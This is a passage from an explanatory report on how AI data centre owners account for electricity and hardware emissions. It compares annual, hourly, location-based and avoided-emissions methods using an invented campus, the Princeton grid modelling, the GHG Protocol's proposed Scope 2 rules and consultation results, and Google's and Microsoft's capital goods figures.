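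The weakness of a local average is that it barely responds to what the owner buys. Suppose the campus's grid were larger, producing 100 million MWh and emitting 40 million tonnes. The owner pays for new wind and solar farms on it, which cut emissions by 613,200 tonnes. The grid average falls from 0.4 to about 0.394 tonnes per MWh, and the owner's reported figure falls by about 5,400 tonnes, less than 1% of the cut. An owner who bought the same number of certificates from an old dam would report no fall, but the difference between the two reports is too small for most readers to notice.

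*Accounting for real decarbonisation of tech supply chains* (Mooldijk and Fraser, 2026), a discussion paper from NewClimate Institute, makes this point about Apple. In 2025 about 39% of the renewable electricity that Apple claimed for its suppliers came from long-term contracts and 55% from certificates bought on their own. A location-based figure would leave out the contracts as well as the certificates. Mooldijk and Fraser would still keep the local average as the foundation and add an hourly-matched figure beside it. An owner who followed their advice would report both 350,400 and 122,600 tonnes.

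For individual products, they want companies to use the grid average by default. A company could use a lower figure only for electricity that it matches hour by hour with new plants on the same grid. If the standard for product footprints adopted this rule and covered AI services, Google would have to calculate much of a Gemini prompt's emissions with its grid average of 345 grams per kWh, rather than the 94 grams it used in its published result.

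### Reporting avoided emissions separately

The grid average measures how carbon-intensive the campus's electricity is, but not how much the wind and solar contracts reduced emissions. At the assumed 0.7 tonnes per MWh, the contracts avoided 613,200 tonnes. In a fourth approach, the owner reports 350,400 tonnes emitted and 613,200 tonnes avoided on separate lines and doesn't subtract one from the other.

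The GHG Protocol is considering a structure of this kind. GHG Protocol's *Actions and Market Instruments Phase 1 Progress Update White Paper* (2026) describes four statements that a company might publish:

- a physical inventory, which assigns emissions by physical flows, such as the average mix of a shared grid
- a market-based inventory, which assigns them by contracts
- an impact statement, which estimates how much an action changed global emissions
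- other indicators, such as the share of purchases that meet set criteria

The working group hasn't decided which of the new statements companies would have to publish.

The reason for keeping an inventory separate from an impact statement is that they involve different kinds of calculation. An inventory divides up actual emissions. An impact statement compares what happened with a baseline, an imagined world in which the company didn't act and whose emissions nobody can measure. GHG Management Institute's *Hourly Matching Claims for Scope 2 Reporting* also favours a separate statement, because companies that buy clean power usually want to claim that they avoided emissions.

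The strongest argument for counting avoided emissions is that it rewards buyers for choosing places where clean power displaces the most carbon. Solar power in West Virginia, where most electricity comes from coal, displaces almost four times as much carbon as the same amount in California, according to an Emissions First Partnership article in Utility Dive. A 50 MW solar farm in West Virginia would therefore displace more carbon than a 100 MW farm in California, yet a company that counts megawatt-hours gets twice the credit for the Californian one. If the invented campus moved its purchases from a grid where they displace 0.7 tonnes per MWh to one where they displace a quarter of that, its avoided emissions would fall from 613,200 tonnes to 153,300. The annual method would give zero in both cases.

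The Emissions First Partnership wants companies to be free to buy clean power anywhere in the world. Its members include Amazon, Meta, General Motors, Intel and Salesforce, according to Meta. Its proposal to the GHG Protocol gives the examples of India and South Africa, whose grids emit 637 and 716 grams per kWh. An American company can't currently count purchases there, because certificates have to come from the market where it uses the electricity.

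But the partnership wants to combine the two numbers, an approach that Frontier's *Clean energy procurement principles*, written for carbon removal companies, calls emissions matching. Its formula is:

Scope 2 emissions = emissions caused by electricity use − emissions avoided by clean power purchases

The campus would then report 350,400 − 613,200 = −262,800 tonnes. It could reach zero by buying about 501,000 MWh, 57% of what it uses. If it bought power where each MWh displaced 0.175 tonnes, it would need about 2 million MWh to reach zero. That gives the owner a good reason to buy power on a dirty grid, but it also lets a campus that runs partly on coal and gas report negative emissions.

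The result also depends on what data the owner has. With annual data, the partnership's proposal lets the owner apply an average factor to electricity use and a marginal factor to purchases, which produces the minus 262,800. With hourly data, the option the proposal ranks first is a marginal factor for both. If the campus and the wind and solar farms were on the same grid, with a marginal rate of 0.7 tonnes per MWh throughout, the two sides would cancel and the owner would report zero. The partnership would require companies to disclose the time period and type of factor they used, so an expert could spot the difference.

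According to the proposal, the method can accommodate hourly matching, but the two give different results. In the earlier example, the campus uses 100 MWh in each of two hours, and its contracts supply 180 MWh at midday and 20 MWh at night. Suppose the grid emits 0.2 tonnes per MWh at midday and 0.6 at night, and that these rates apply both to the power the campus uses and to the power its contracts displace.

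| What the owner counts | Tonnes over the two hours |
|---|---|
| All purchases, in MWh | 0 |
| Use minus avoided emissions | 32 |
| Only purchases in the same hour | 48 |
| The local grid, with no purchases | 80 |

Under the partnership's formula, the midday surplus still cancels some of the night-time emissions, but less than it would if every surplus kilowatt-hour counted in full. Building rules with hourly source factors work the same way.

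Reporting avoided emissions on a separate line prevents the negative total, but the estimate is just as uncertain. If developers would have built half of the wind and solar capacity without the campus's contracts, the avoided emissions would be 306,600 tonnes, less than the campus emits. Readers may also subtract the avoided emissions from the campus's emissions themselves.

WattTime is one advocate of counting avoided emissions wherever they occur. Its *Impact Accounting and Hourly Matching* claims that a global approach could cut 370% more emissions than local hourly matching. WattTime is an interested party because it supplies the kind of marginal emissions data this approach needs.

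The four approaches don't have four separate groups of supporters. Amazon, General Motors and Salesforce belong to the Emissions First Partnership and also signed the letter asking for stricter matching to stay optional. WattTime signed the letter too. Its co-founder, Gavin McCormick, told Trellis that he wanted a "third option" that was cheaper than hourly matching and did more for the climate. Michael Gillenwater, who runs the GHG Management Institute, criticised the letter for implying that annual matching is good, but he also doubted that the hourly proposal would help the environment.

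### Adding the hardware

None of the electricity figures includes the servers. Adding the assumed 50,000 tonnes a year for making them changes the totals as follows.

| What the owner counts | Electricity only (tonnes) | With hardware (tonnes) | Hardware's share of emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year's purchases | 0 | 50,000 | 100% |
| Purchases in the same hour on the same grid | 122,600 | 172,600 | 29% |
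| The local grid mix | 350,400 | 400,400 | 12% |
| The local grid mix, with avoided emissions reported separately | 350,400 emitted, 613,200 avoided | 400,400 emitted, 613,200 avoided | 12% |

Counting the hardware raises each total by the same amount, but only the annual claim starts at zero. An owner who counts a year's purchases therefore has the most to gain from leaving the hardware out.

The hardware figure raises the same accounting questions as the electricity figure, because chip factories also run largely on purchased power. Mooldijk and Fraser found that Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft use market-based figures for their supply chains, although current GHG Protocol rules call for location-based ones. Apple's manufacturing emissions in 2025 were 32.3 million tonnes by the location-based method and 8.1 million by the market-based one. If certificates and contracts reduced the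 campus's hardware figure in the same proportion, it would fall from 50,000 tonnes to about 12,500.

### Where the views part

The disagreement with the largest effect on the numbers is over whether purchases change what developers build. If the wind and solar farms would have existed without the campus's contracts, the contracts avoided zero emissions rather than 613,200 tonnes, and an owner who reported emissions of 0 or 122,600 tonnes would be taking credit for other people's investments. If the contracts did bring about the farms, an owner who reported only the 350,400-tonne figure would get almost no credit for a large cut in emissions.

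The value of matching the hour and the place depends on the reader's question. A reader who asks what power could have served the campus needs both conditions, and the difference between 0 and 122,600 tonnes matters to them. A reader who asks what the purchases did for the climate may care much less, because carbon dioxide has the same effect wherever it comes from. But the hour still matters to the second reader if surplus midday solar power displaces other solar power instead of coal.

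Companies and standard-setters also disagree about whether a claim should include hardware and offsets. The owner could bring the annual total back to zero by buying 50,000 credits. Pless and Torcellini allowed a class D building to use purchased emissions credits, while the 2024 US definition of a zero-emissions building excluded offsets. The building rules therefore give an AI developer no settled precedent.

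The last dispute is whether it is enough for the owner to state the boundary. Publishing the whole table above, with its assumptions, would mislead nobody who read it. The SBTi's new disclosure rule for large users is a step towards this, and Wright reported that it could expose gaps behind electricity tariffs that suppliers sell as "100% renewable". The seventeen researchers don't think disclosure would be enough. They say the current market-based method doesn't produce a legitimate inventory of a company's emissions, and a label wouldn't change how the company calculated the figure.

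## Whether purchased clean power lowers emissions

The campus example used an assumed rate to calculate its 613,200 tonnes of avoided emissions. A real purchase lowers emissions only if it leads to more clean generation overall and that generation replaces fossil fuel. Paying for a wind farm doesn't add clean generation if the farm takes the place of one that another developer would have built.

### How a payment can lead to a new plant

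Suppose a developer needs to earn $40 per MWh over a wind farm's life to cover its costs, but expects to sell the power for $36. The developer won't build the farm unless certificates bring in at least another $4 per MWh. If the developer expected to sell the power for $42, the developer would build the farm anyway and the certificate money would be extra profit. It would also be extra profit for the owner of a fifty-year-old dam, unless the dam was about to close for lack of money.

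A long-term contract can get a project built even if the buyer pays no more than the market price. Lenders charge more when a project's income is uncertain, so a fixed price for 15 years may let the developer borrow more cheaply. If that cuts the price the project needs from $40 per MWh to $35, and the market price is $36, the project can go ahead only with the contract.

*Certificates without Electrons?* (Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which a data centre operator chooses between certificates, power purchase agreements and its own plant beside the servers. Developers decide whether to build, and their financing costs depend on how risky their income is. In the model, unbundled certificates lead to almost no new plants, while on-site generation with storage leads to the most because it removes the developer's income risk.

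That ranking follows from the model's assumptions. The paper's data instead concern how AI demand affects local grids. The researchers compared areas around data centres with similar areas elsewhere, before and after the release of large AI models. Near the data centres, fossil generation rose by hundreds of gigawatt-hours, and wholesale prices rose by up to 25% in the most affected zone of PJM, a grid in the eastern United States. Release dates are a rough guide to when the computing happened, and the researchers had verified training information for just four models. The results suggest that annual certificates did not prevent local fossil generation from rising, but they can't be used to determine how many plants the certificates financed elsewhere.

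### When a payment changes nothing

Many American states require utilities to supply a minimum share of renewable power, and utilities use certificates to prove they have done so. If certificates are scarce, each one that a company buys voluntarily is one that a utility can't use, so someone has to build another plant to meet the quota. If there are more certificates than the quotas require, the company is buying spare ones, and utilities can meet the quotas without another plant.

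Researchers at Princeton University expected the second situation in the western United States. In the question-and-answer document for ESIG's webinar *System-Level Impacts of Voluntary Carbon-Free Electricity Procurement Strategies* (2023), they put the quotas at about 34% of the region's electricity demand and the supply of qualifying power at 43%. Voluntary buyers would have to use up the difference before their purchases created a need for more plants.

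Companies can also lower their reported emissions by swapping contracts, even though the grid's total emissions stay the same. Suppose a data centre has a contract for 100 MWh from a gas plant that emits 0.4 tonnes per MWh, and a factory on the same grid has one for 100 MWh from a wind farm. If they exchange contracts, the data centre's market-based emissions fall by 40 tonnes and the factory's rise by 40, but both plants run as before. *Carbon-Aware Data Center Workload Allocation* (2026) proves a general version of this result. Whenever two buyers have contracts with two different generators in the same period, there are infinitely many ways to divide the power between them without changing the grid's physical operation.

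In this example the factory's reported emissions rise, so the total across all companies is still correct, unless the factory doesn't report its emissions or calculates them using a plain grid average.

### Studies of certificates and corporate targets

In the best-known study of certificates, published in 2022, Bjørn, Matthews and colleagues recalculated the Scope 2 emissions of companies with science-based targets, which are emission targets that companies derive from the Paris Agreement's temperature goals. When they left out the reductions from certificates, the companies' combined emissions no longer fell fast enough between 2015 and 2019 to match the 1.5°C goal.

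The Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *Companies' Climate Goals in Jeopardy from Flawed Energy Credits* reports a projection that, if the existing trend continued and the accounting rules did not change, 42% of the Scope 2 cuts companies had pledged would not be real reductions. For a company that matched this average, 42,000 tonnes of a pledged 100,000-tonne cut would exist only in its accounts.

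The 42% depends on a premise the study took from earlier research, which suggested that buying certificates was unlikely to lead to more renewable generation. *Renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets* (University of Edinburgh Business School, 2022) measured how heavily companies relied on certificates, but did not test whether certificates led to new plants. If one certificate in five did lead to new generation, the share of pledged cuts that weren't real would be closer to 34%.

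Bjørn, Lund and Brander (2025), in *Up to half of companies would be behind on their climate targets*, adjusted the market-based emissions of 206 companies under three possible restrictions on which clean power counts. The first required the plant to be near the buyer, the second limited the plant's age, and the third accepted only power purchase agreements. Under stricter rules, up to half of the companies would be behind on their targets.

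The 2025 study shows that many companies' progress depends on what the rules let them count, but not that the stricter rules would identify purchases that lower emissions. A three-year-old wind farm near the buyer would pass the tests of age and distance even if its developer didn't need the buyer's money.

There is less evidence on long-term contracts, and much of it consists of totals. Trellis reports that virtual power purchase agreements, in which the buyer guarantees a plant a price without taking delivery of its power, have financed 100 gigawatts of clean power in the United States since 2014. The Princeton researchers cite industry figures showing that large buyers contracted for 11 gigawatts in 2021, about a third of the renewable capacity that developers added in the country that year. Both figures count every plant with a contract, including any that would have found another customer.

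### Modelling three ways of buying

*System-level Impacts of Voluntary Carbon-free Electricity Procurement Strategies*, by Xu, Ricks and colleagues, simulates the western United States grid in 2030 with and without companies' purchases of clean power. It is the Princeton study that the two sides in the debate over accounting rules discuss most often. The study used GenX, an open-source program that finds the cheapest combination of power plants, storage and transmission lines that can meet demand.

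The researchers assumed that 10% or 25% of commercial and industrial electricity demand, in either California or Wyoming and Colorado, belonged to buyers of clean power. The buyers had to use new plants in their own region. They followed one of three strategies:

- Annual matching requires the buyers' plants to generate as much in a year as the buyers use.
- Hourly matching requires the plants, with any batteries, to cover between 84% and 100% of the buyers' use in the same hour.
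- Emissions matching multiplies each hour's use and each hour's clean generation by the grid's short-run marginal emission rate, and requires the two annual totals to be equal.

The short-run marginal rate is the change in emissions when demand changes slightly and no one builds or closes a plant. For each case, the researchers ran the model again without the voluntary buyers and compared total emissions. As a benchmark, they also ran it without the buyers' electricity demand, since a buyer whose purchases fully cancel its emissions should have about the same effect as one that uses no electricity. Removing that demand cut emissions by about 0.25 tonnes per MWh in California and by more than 0.4 in Wyoming and Colorado, where coal supplies much of the power.

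| Strategy | Emission cut, California (tonnes per MWh) | Extra cost, California ($ per MWh) | Emission cut, Wyoming and Colorado (tonnes per MWh) | Extra cost, Wyoming and Colorado ($ per MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual matching | About 0 | 0 to 4 | About 0 | 0 |
| Emissions matching | About 0 | 0 to 6 | About 0 | 0 |
| Hourly matching, 100% | More than 0.25 | Up to 27 | 0.2 to more than 0.4 | 6 to 15 |

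Annual matching had almost no effect on emissions, even though the buyers could use only new, local plants, a much stricter condition than the current market-based method imposes. The buyers chose the cheapest renewable power, which was solar in California and wind in Wyoming and Colorado. Solar farms in a region all produce at about the same time, so the buyers' extra farms lowered midday power prices. Other developers then built fewer solar farms, and gas plants ran about as much as before.

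Emissions matching failed for the same reason. In California, gas plants were often the ones that responded to small changes in demand, even at midday. The short-run rate therefore gave solar power almost as much credit at noon as at other times, even though over several years an extra solar farm mostly replaced another solar farm.

Hourly matching forced the buyers to pay for clean power when wind and solar output was low. They bought a mix of solar, wind, geothermal and battery power, and at targets near 100% they also bought power from newer technologies, such as gas plants with carbon capture. Other developers had less reason to build such projects, so the purchases replaced more fossil generation.

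If the model's California results applied to the invented campus, its annual purchases would avoid roughly no emissions, instead of the 613,200 tonnes in the earlier example. Full hourly matching would avoid at least 219,000 tonnes and cost up to $24 million more a year.

The extra cost depends heavily on the target. In California it was $8 per MWh for an 84% match and as much as $27 for a full match, compared with a wholesale cost of about $34. Newer technologies reduced the extra cost of a full match by about 20%. Full hourly matching cost $70 to $80 per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided in California and $20 to $40 in Wyoming and Colorado. Annual matching cost about $180 per tonne in the one set of California cases where it cut emissions slightly, with 25% of demand taking part, although it seems nearly free compared with hourly matching.

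Nellissery and Todea (2026) give a higher estimate in *GHG Protocol Scope 2 Accounting Consultation Feedback*. They work for a Canadian group that supports corporate buyers of renewable power, and the group calculated that hourly matching would raise the cost of power purchase agreements by 98% to 139%, depending on the sector. The Princeton figure isn't directly comparable, because it is an addition to the buyer's wholesale cost of electricity. The group also found that annual matching already covers about 40% of hours, and that each further hour costs more to match. It argues for targets between 40% and 100% as a first step.

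A low hourly score is therefore weak evidence that purchases lower emissions. Google's score of 65% for 2025 is below the lowest target the Princeton researchers tested, and it includes clean power that was already on the grid.

### Where the models disagree

The Princeton result changes if clean power is scarce. The researchers ran the model again with a law requiring 80% of the region's electricity to be carbon-free, up from the 74% that developers would have supplied anyway. Every extra purchase then required extra clean generation, and all three strategies cut emissions. Annual matching was the cheapest, at $10 to $40 per tonne avoided, compared with $20 to $100 for hourly matching, but hourly matching still cut more emissions overall.

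The main dispute is over how many clean plants developers would build without voluntary buyers. The Princeton model assumed the tax credits in the 2022 Inflation Reduction Act, worth 30% of a plant's cost or $26 per MWh. In July 2025 Congress voted to end these credits early for wind and solar power. Developers without the credits need more money from elsewhere, so corporate contracts may now matter more than they did in the model. Demand from data centres has the opposite effect, because it raises power prices and so makes more plants profitable without voluntary buyers.

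The model also simulates a well-functioning competitive market, in which developers build any plant that would pay for itself. It therefore leaves out developers who have profitable projects but can't borrow without a long-term contract. In Golden and colleagues' model, which includes this problem, contracts could lead to new plants at no extra cost to the buyer. If many developers are in this position, the Princeton study understates the effect of annual matching through long-term contracts, but it would still be right about certificates that companies buy from year to year.

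Much of the disagreement over emissions matching comes from whether a study takes a short-run or a long-run view. Xu and colleagues note that an earlier comparison found emissions matching the most cost-effective of the three strategies. That comparison used fixed short-run emission rates, so it could not show developers cancelling projects in response. Short-run rates are a reasonable guide to the immediate effect of a company switching on more servers, but a poor guide to the effect of a 15-year contract, because power companies have time to change what they build.

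Hydrogen production raises the same question about large new electricity users, and studies of it differ on how consistently annual matching fails to limit emissions. *Electrolyzers Bidding in Electricity Markets under Green Hydrogen Regulations and Uncertainty* (2025) summarises them. Ricks and colleagues found in 2023 that hydrogen made with electricity under annual matching always caused more emissions than ordinary hydrogen made from natural gas. Zeyen and colleagues found in 2024 that annual or monthly matching could also avoid large increases, depending on the grid's power plants and on whether the hydrogen plant could stop when power was scarce. A review by Langer and colleagues concluded that annual matching can't guarantee lower emissions, and that hourly matching reduced them significantly across the studies. This flexibility matters for AI because servers that run day and night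 are more like the inflexible hydrogen plants.

Other modelling broadly supports the Princeton ranking. *On the means, costs, and system-level impacts of 24/7 carbon-free energy procurement* (2024) found that hourly matching lowers emissions across the regions and periods it modelled, and that its advantage over annual matching grows as grids get cleaner. The study treated all the buyers as a single customer, which makes matching easier than it would be for many separate companies. *System Effects of 24/7 Carbon-Free Electricity Procurement*, from the American electricity research institute EPRI, also found smaller effects from annual matching. But EPRI's *System Impacts of 24/7 Carbon-Free Electricity Procurement and "Emissionality" Strategies* notes that the benefits of hourly matching depend on policy, region and available technologies.

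Even in the Princeton model, hourly matching could do little to cut emissions. The researchers normally limited how much surplus power buyers could sell. When they removed the limit in Wyoming and Colorado, buyers with 10% of demand bought more than five times as much wind power as they used, so that some wind was available in most hours. They sold the rest, which displaced other wind farms and almost eliminated the cuts in emissions.

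### The GHG Protocol's proposed rules

In July 2025 the GHG Protocol's standards board voted 10 to 1 to send new Scope 2 rules to public consultation (GHG Protocol, 2025). A working group of about 45 experts had spent two years drafting them. The proposal kept both the location-based and market-based figures, but tightened the rules on what companies can count in the market-based figure.

Hourly matching would apply to any company that uses certificates or contracts to lower its market-based figure, unless it is exempt. Companies without hourly data could estimate their hourly use from a standard pattern for their type of business or, failing that, from a flat average. Matching by the hour is a compromise, since grid operators adjust power plants every few minutes.

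Today, the United States and the European Union each count as a single market. A deliverability requirement would replace these markets with regions that follow the grid. A company could still count power from outside its region if it showed that the lines between the two regions had spare capacity, or that its contract included physical delivery.

The proposal also covered clean power that customers pay for through ordinary tariffs or taxes, such as the output of public dams. In GHG Protocol's example, such plants supply 20% of a region's power, and a company there could count 20% of its electricity as clean. To report zero emissions, the company would need contracts or certificates for the other 80%, and it could not buy other customers' shares of those plants' output.

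Where no residual mix exists, a company would have to assume that its unmatched electricity came from fossil fuels. At a fossil rate of 0.7 tonnes per MWh, the owner of the invented campus would report about 214,600 tonnes for its unmatched hours, compared with 122,600 at the grid average. The higher figure gives companies on poorly documented grids a reason to ask for better data.

Two other parts of the proposal would weaken its effect. The first is the exemption for smaller users, which would cover most companies but little of the electricity. One respondent to the consultation cited figures showing that 7% of the companies that report to CDP, a climate disclosure organisation, buy more than 76% of the electricity.

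The legacy clause matters more for AI than the exemption does, because the large developers use too much electricity to be exempt. The clause would let companies keep counting contracts they have already signed, even if the power comes at the wrong time or from the wrong grid. Some contracts run until 2040. If the owner of the invented campus had signed all its contracts before the cut-off date, it could keep reporting zero for years after the new rules began.

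The Princeton study required companies to buy from new plants, but the proposal did not. A company could meet both conditions by buying power from an old dam on its own grid, so the study's results don't show that the proposed rules would lower emissions. The proposal also set no limit on selling surplus power. GHG Protocol presents the rules mainly as a way to make inventories more accurate. It says research suggests the rules would send better price signals, and accepts that annual matching can be effective and cheaper in some circumstances.

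A separate consultation, opened on the same day, 20 October 2025, asked how companies should estimate the emissions they avoid by buying clean power or taking other action on the grid (GHG Protocol, 2025). The answers will go to a different working group, which is writing rules for reporting the effects of companies' actions in every sector (GHG Protocol, *Consequential Electricity Sector Emissions Impacts Public Consultation*, 2025). The GHG Protocol has said that no new Scope 2 requirement will take effect before that group's rules are ready. Companies would then have a place to report contracts that fail the tests of hour and place.

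### What the respondents wanted

The nearly 1,100 respondents to the Scope 2 consultation could rate each proposal from 1 to 5. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Summary* (2026), published in July and corrected in August, counts a 4 or 5 as support and a 1 or 2 as low or no support.

| Respondents | Hourly matching: support | Hourly matching: low or none | Deliverability: support | Deliverability: low or none |
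|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 12% | 82% | 19% | 71% |
| Industry groups | 12% | 82% | 13% | 71% |
| Energy suppliers and utilities | 26% | 62% | 29% | 61% |
| Consultants | 33% | 59% | 48% | 41% |
| Academics | 48% | 45% | 46% | 39% |
| Non-profit organisations | 49% | 45% | 55% | 36% |
| Data and software providers | 81% | 19% | 80% | 15% |
| All respondents | 22% | 70% | 30% | 59% |

Companies and industry groups gave 505 of the 909 answers on hourly matching. Without them, support rises to about 36%, still a minority. Some of the groups are small, with only 31 academics and 21 data providers answering the question.

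Support also varied by region. In Europe, 30% of respondents supported hourly matching, compared with 16% in North America and 15% in East Asia.

Measures that would soften the rules were far more popular. Exemptions from hourly matching had 76% support, and the legacy clause had 90%. Academics supported the legacy clause as much as companies did, with 91% in favour. Many respondents supported exemptions only because they didn't want hourly matching to be mandatory at all.

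Of the 517 people who answered a question about a separate measure of avoided emissions, 234 said it wouldn't change their view of the Scope 2 proposals, 157 said it would or might, and 126 opposed having one. A few pointed out that the suggested measure counted the emissions that purchases avoid but not those that a company's electricity use causes.

In July 2026 the GHG Protocol's board discussed two explanations of how buying clean power could cut emissions, according to its minutes, *Independent Standard Board* (2026). The first, "Three Pillars", is that buyers should have to buy power from new plants on their own grid, generated in the same hour they use it, so that their money pays for clean power where and when they need it. The second, "Market Expansion", is that simple annual rules attract more buyers and so bring more money to renewable power.

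In an informal poll, a large majority of the board favoured developing a separate market-based measure for each view, each with its own rules and permitted claims. The board hasn't decided whether companies would have to report both, only the stricter one, or neither. The "Three Pillars" measure would add the requirement for new plants that the 2025 proposal lacked. Trellis reports that a draft of the GHG Protocol's combined corporate standard is due for consultation in the second quarter of 2027. The GHG Protocol had earlier expected to publish the final Scope 2 rules late in 2027 and phase them in over several years.

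### Preferences and evidence

The consultation shows what people who answered a long technical survey would prefer, but not which rules would lower emissions. Both sides had interests at stake, since most large companies would report higher emissions under hourly matching, and data and software providers could sell the tools that companies would need.

Evidence supports the opponents' objections about cost. Among respondents who rated hourly matching low, 86% worried about the burden and expense of reporting. In both the Princeton and Canadian estimates, matching every hour costs considerably more.

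Their most common worry, selected by 87% of them, was that a strict rule would discourage companies from buying clean power. Nobody has tested this prediction, because no large market has yet required hourly matching in corporate emissions reports. The Princeton model can't test it either, since the researchers fixed the share of buyers who took part.

How much it matters depends on what annual purchases achieve:

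total cut = electricity used by participating buyers × cut per MWh

Suppose hourly matching cuts 0.25 tonnes per MWh but half of the buyers drop out. The cut is then 0.125 tonnes for each MWh the original group used, and annual matching would do better only if it cut more than that. If annual matching cuts nothing, as in most of the Princeton cases, losing half of the buyers does no harm to the climate. But if long-term contracts do lead to new plants, losing those buyers could do serious harm.

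Other opponents, 71% of those who gave a low rating, doubted that hourly matching would make inventories more accurate. Modelling can't resolve this question, because the answer depends on whether a Scope 2 figure should describe the power that could have served a company or only record what it bought.

Supporters also relied on predictions. Of those who rated hourly matching highly, 82% expected it to send price signals for clean power at times and places where little is available. The modelling supports this prediction if the plants are new, but most supporters who made the argument in their comments cited no specific study.

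Some supporters of limiting purchases to deliverable power complained that Norway sells the rest of Europe certificates for much more power than its lines could carry there, and that Texas receives a disproportionate share of American purchases. Among opponents, 87% feared that narrower markets would stop companies investing where clean power would cut the most emissions, and 75% feared a shift from long-term contracts to cheap certificates. Both sides could be right, since the supporters were concerned with the accuracy of inventories and the opponents with investment.

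### What would settle the question

Researchers could estimate the average effect of many contracts, though they can't measure the effect of a single one. Companies buying clean power often choose between several competing projects, so researchers could follow both the projects that narrowly won a contract and those that narrowly lost. If developers went on to build 90 of 100 winners and 60 of 100 losers, the contracts would account for about 30 of the 90 plants, or a third. Buyers and developers would have to share their bids, which they usually keep confidential.

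This comparison would overstate the contracts' effect if the winning projects took customers or grid connections from the losing ones, because the contracts would then have caused some of the losers to fail. Researchers would also need to compare whole grids, including the hourly output of their fossil plants.

Researchers could gather that evidence if the GHG Protocol introduces the new rules in stages. Some respondents suggested starting in the United Kingdom and parts of Europe, where hourly data is good, and giving other regions until 2030 or later. Researchers could then measure how investment in storage and in clean power that runs at night changes after each region's start date. They would need to allow for earlier trends, because the regions that are ready first differ from the others in many ways.

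An exemption threshold would also help test whether companies stop buying. Companies just above and just below the threshold should be similar, apart from the rule they follow. If those above it buy much less clean power after the rule begins, the opponents' main prediction is right. GHG Protocol notes that some companies might split up their operations to stay below the threshold, which would complicate the comparison.

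Certificates need a different test, and Microsoft's decision to stop buying them on the spot market offers one, because it removed several million MWh of annual demand. If certificate prices and construction of new plants barely changed where Microsoft used to buy, that would support the view that spot certificates pay for little new power. The result would be hard to interpret on its own, because other buyers entered and left the market in the same period.

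Finally, researchers could test the models against the past. They could give a model the costs, laws and corporate purchases of 2015, have it predict which plants developers would build by 2025, and compare the prediction with the plants that exist. If the model predicted too few wind and solar farms without corporate contracts but got the other plants about right, that would suggest the contracts mattered. Companies could make these tests easier by publishing, for each contract, the date they signed it, the date construction began, the plant's grid and its hourly output. The SBTi rules that Wright describes will produce some of the hourly figures, but they won't show whether the developer needed the contract to build.

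## Hardware manufacture and offsets

A company's clean power contracts do not reduce the emissions from making its servers, which occur at other companies' mines, chip factories and assembly plants. Google and Microsoft now report more emissions from hardware and buildings than from electricity, after counting their clean power purchases.

Most of these emissions fall under "capital goods", the Scope 3 category for things a company buys and uses for years, such as servers, network equipment and data centres. Microsoft publishes six years of figures.

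| Fiscal year | Capital goods (million tonnes) | Market-based electricity (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3.43 | 0.46 |
| 2021 | 4.09 | 0.43 |
| 2022 | 4.79 | 0.29 |
| 2023 | 5.99 | 0.39 |
| 2024 | 6.29 | 0.26 |
| 2025 | 9.04 | 2.71 |

Microsoft's capital goods emissions rose by 44% in fiscal 2025. Its other Scope 3 emissions fell by about 0.8 million tonnes, so all of the increase in its Scope 3 emissions came from capital goods.

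Google's emissions from capital goods were 8.98 million tonnes in 2025, according to the schedule that Ernst & Young reviewed. That is more than three times its market-based electricity emissions of 2.8 million tonnes. The capital goods figure also includes emissions from the electricity used by devices Google sold, which the company does not report separately for business confidentiality. Google describes these device emissions as a small part of its Scope 3 total.

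Capital goods make up 48% of Google's total emissions and 43% of Microsoft's if the total uses market-based electricity emissions. With location-based electricity emissions, the shares fall to 29% and 30%.

Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) attributes most of the growth in Google's emissions to the manufacture of AI hardware, including chips and servers. Data centre construction also produces emissions, which The Heart of Tech's *Google's Environmental Report Splits the AI Story in Two* puts at about 2.3 million tonnes in 2025.

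Under GHG Protocol rules, a company counts all the emissions from making a server in the year it buys the server. If making the servers for the invented campus emitted 300,000 tonnes, the owner would report all of it in the first year and none in the next five. The earlier calculations spread the same amount over six years, at 50,000 tonnes a year. Annual reports therefore overstate the hardware emissions of a company that is expanding quickly and understate those of a company that has stopped buying but still runs its old machines.

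### How companies estimate manufacturing emissions

A data centre's meters measure its electricity use, but the operator has to estimate the emissions from making its servers. Companies combine three methods to do this.

In a life-cycle assessment, engineers list a product's parts and materials, estimate the emissions from producing each, and add them up. Google uses these assessments for the components that cause the most emissions and fills gaps with generic data. Microsoft models a representative sample of its cloud hardware and applies the results to the rest.

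A quicker method multiplies spending by an industry's average emissions per dollar. Some of Microsoft's averages come from a British government table published in March 2014, which the company adjusts for inflation and exchange rates. If an operator pays $300 million for 1,000 servers and the average is 150 tonnes per million dollars, the estimate is 45,000 tonnes. If a shortage raises the price to $400 million, the estimate rises to 60,000 tonnes, although the factories made the same machines.

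The third method uses the suppliers' own emissions. Google collects these through CDP and takes a share of each supplier's total in proportion to what it spends there. Prices distort this too. If a supplier's two customers buy chips that needed the same materials and energy, but one pays four times as much, that customer is assigned 80% of the emissions.

Microsoft now estimates emissions from some purchased services by multiplying the hours worked by the supplier's emissions per hour, partly so that price changes don't affect the result.

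Microsoft calculated 78% of its capital goods emissions with supplier data, while Google obtained data for about 7% of its own from suppliers and other partners. These shares don't measure the figures' reliability, because a supplier's company-wide average counts as supplier data but may describe a particular chip less well than an engineering model does.

Supplier data may be market-based, so the dispute over clean power purchases also affects the hardware figure. Suppose a chip factory emits 100,000 tonnes under the location-based method, 70,000 of them from electricity. If it buys certificates for 90% of that electricity, its market-based total falls to 37,000 tonnes. A customer that took half the factory's output would then count 18,500 tonnes instead of 50,000, even if the factory and its grid ran as before.

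Google has asked its highest-impact suppliers to match all the electricity they use to make its products with clean power by the end of 2029, according to ESG Today's *Google Cuts Operational Emissions*. More than 75 suppliers have signed up, and Google estimates the programme could cut emissions by up to 8 million tonnes, according to *Google's Carbon Emissions Fall, But AI Makes Its Net-Zero "Moonshoot" Goal Harder*. Google also buys certificates for emissions it can't trace to a particular supplier.

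Many of these suppliers are in Asia. Brandt blamed the 25% rise in Google's supply chain emissions partly on grids in the region that lack carbon-free power because land is scarce, construction is expensive and policies hinder development. To reach 100%, suppliers there may have to rely on distant or unbundled certificates, which probably fund little new power.

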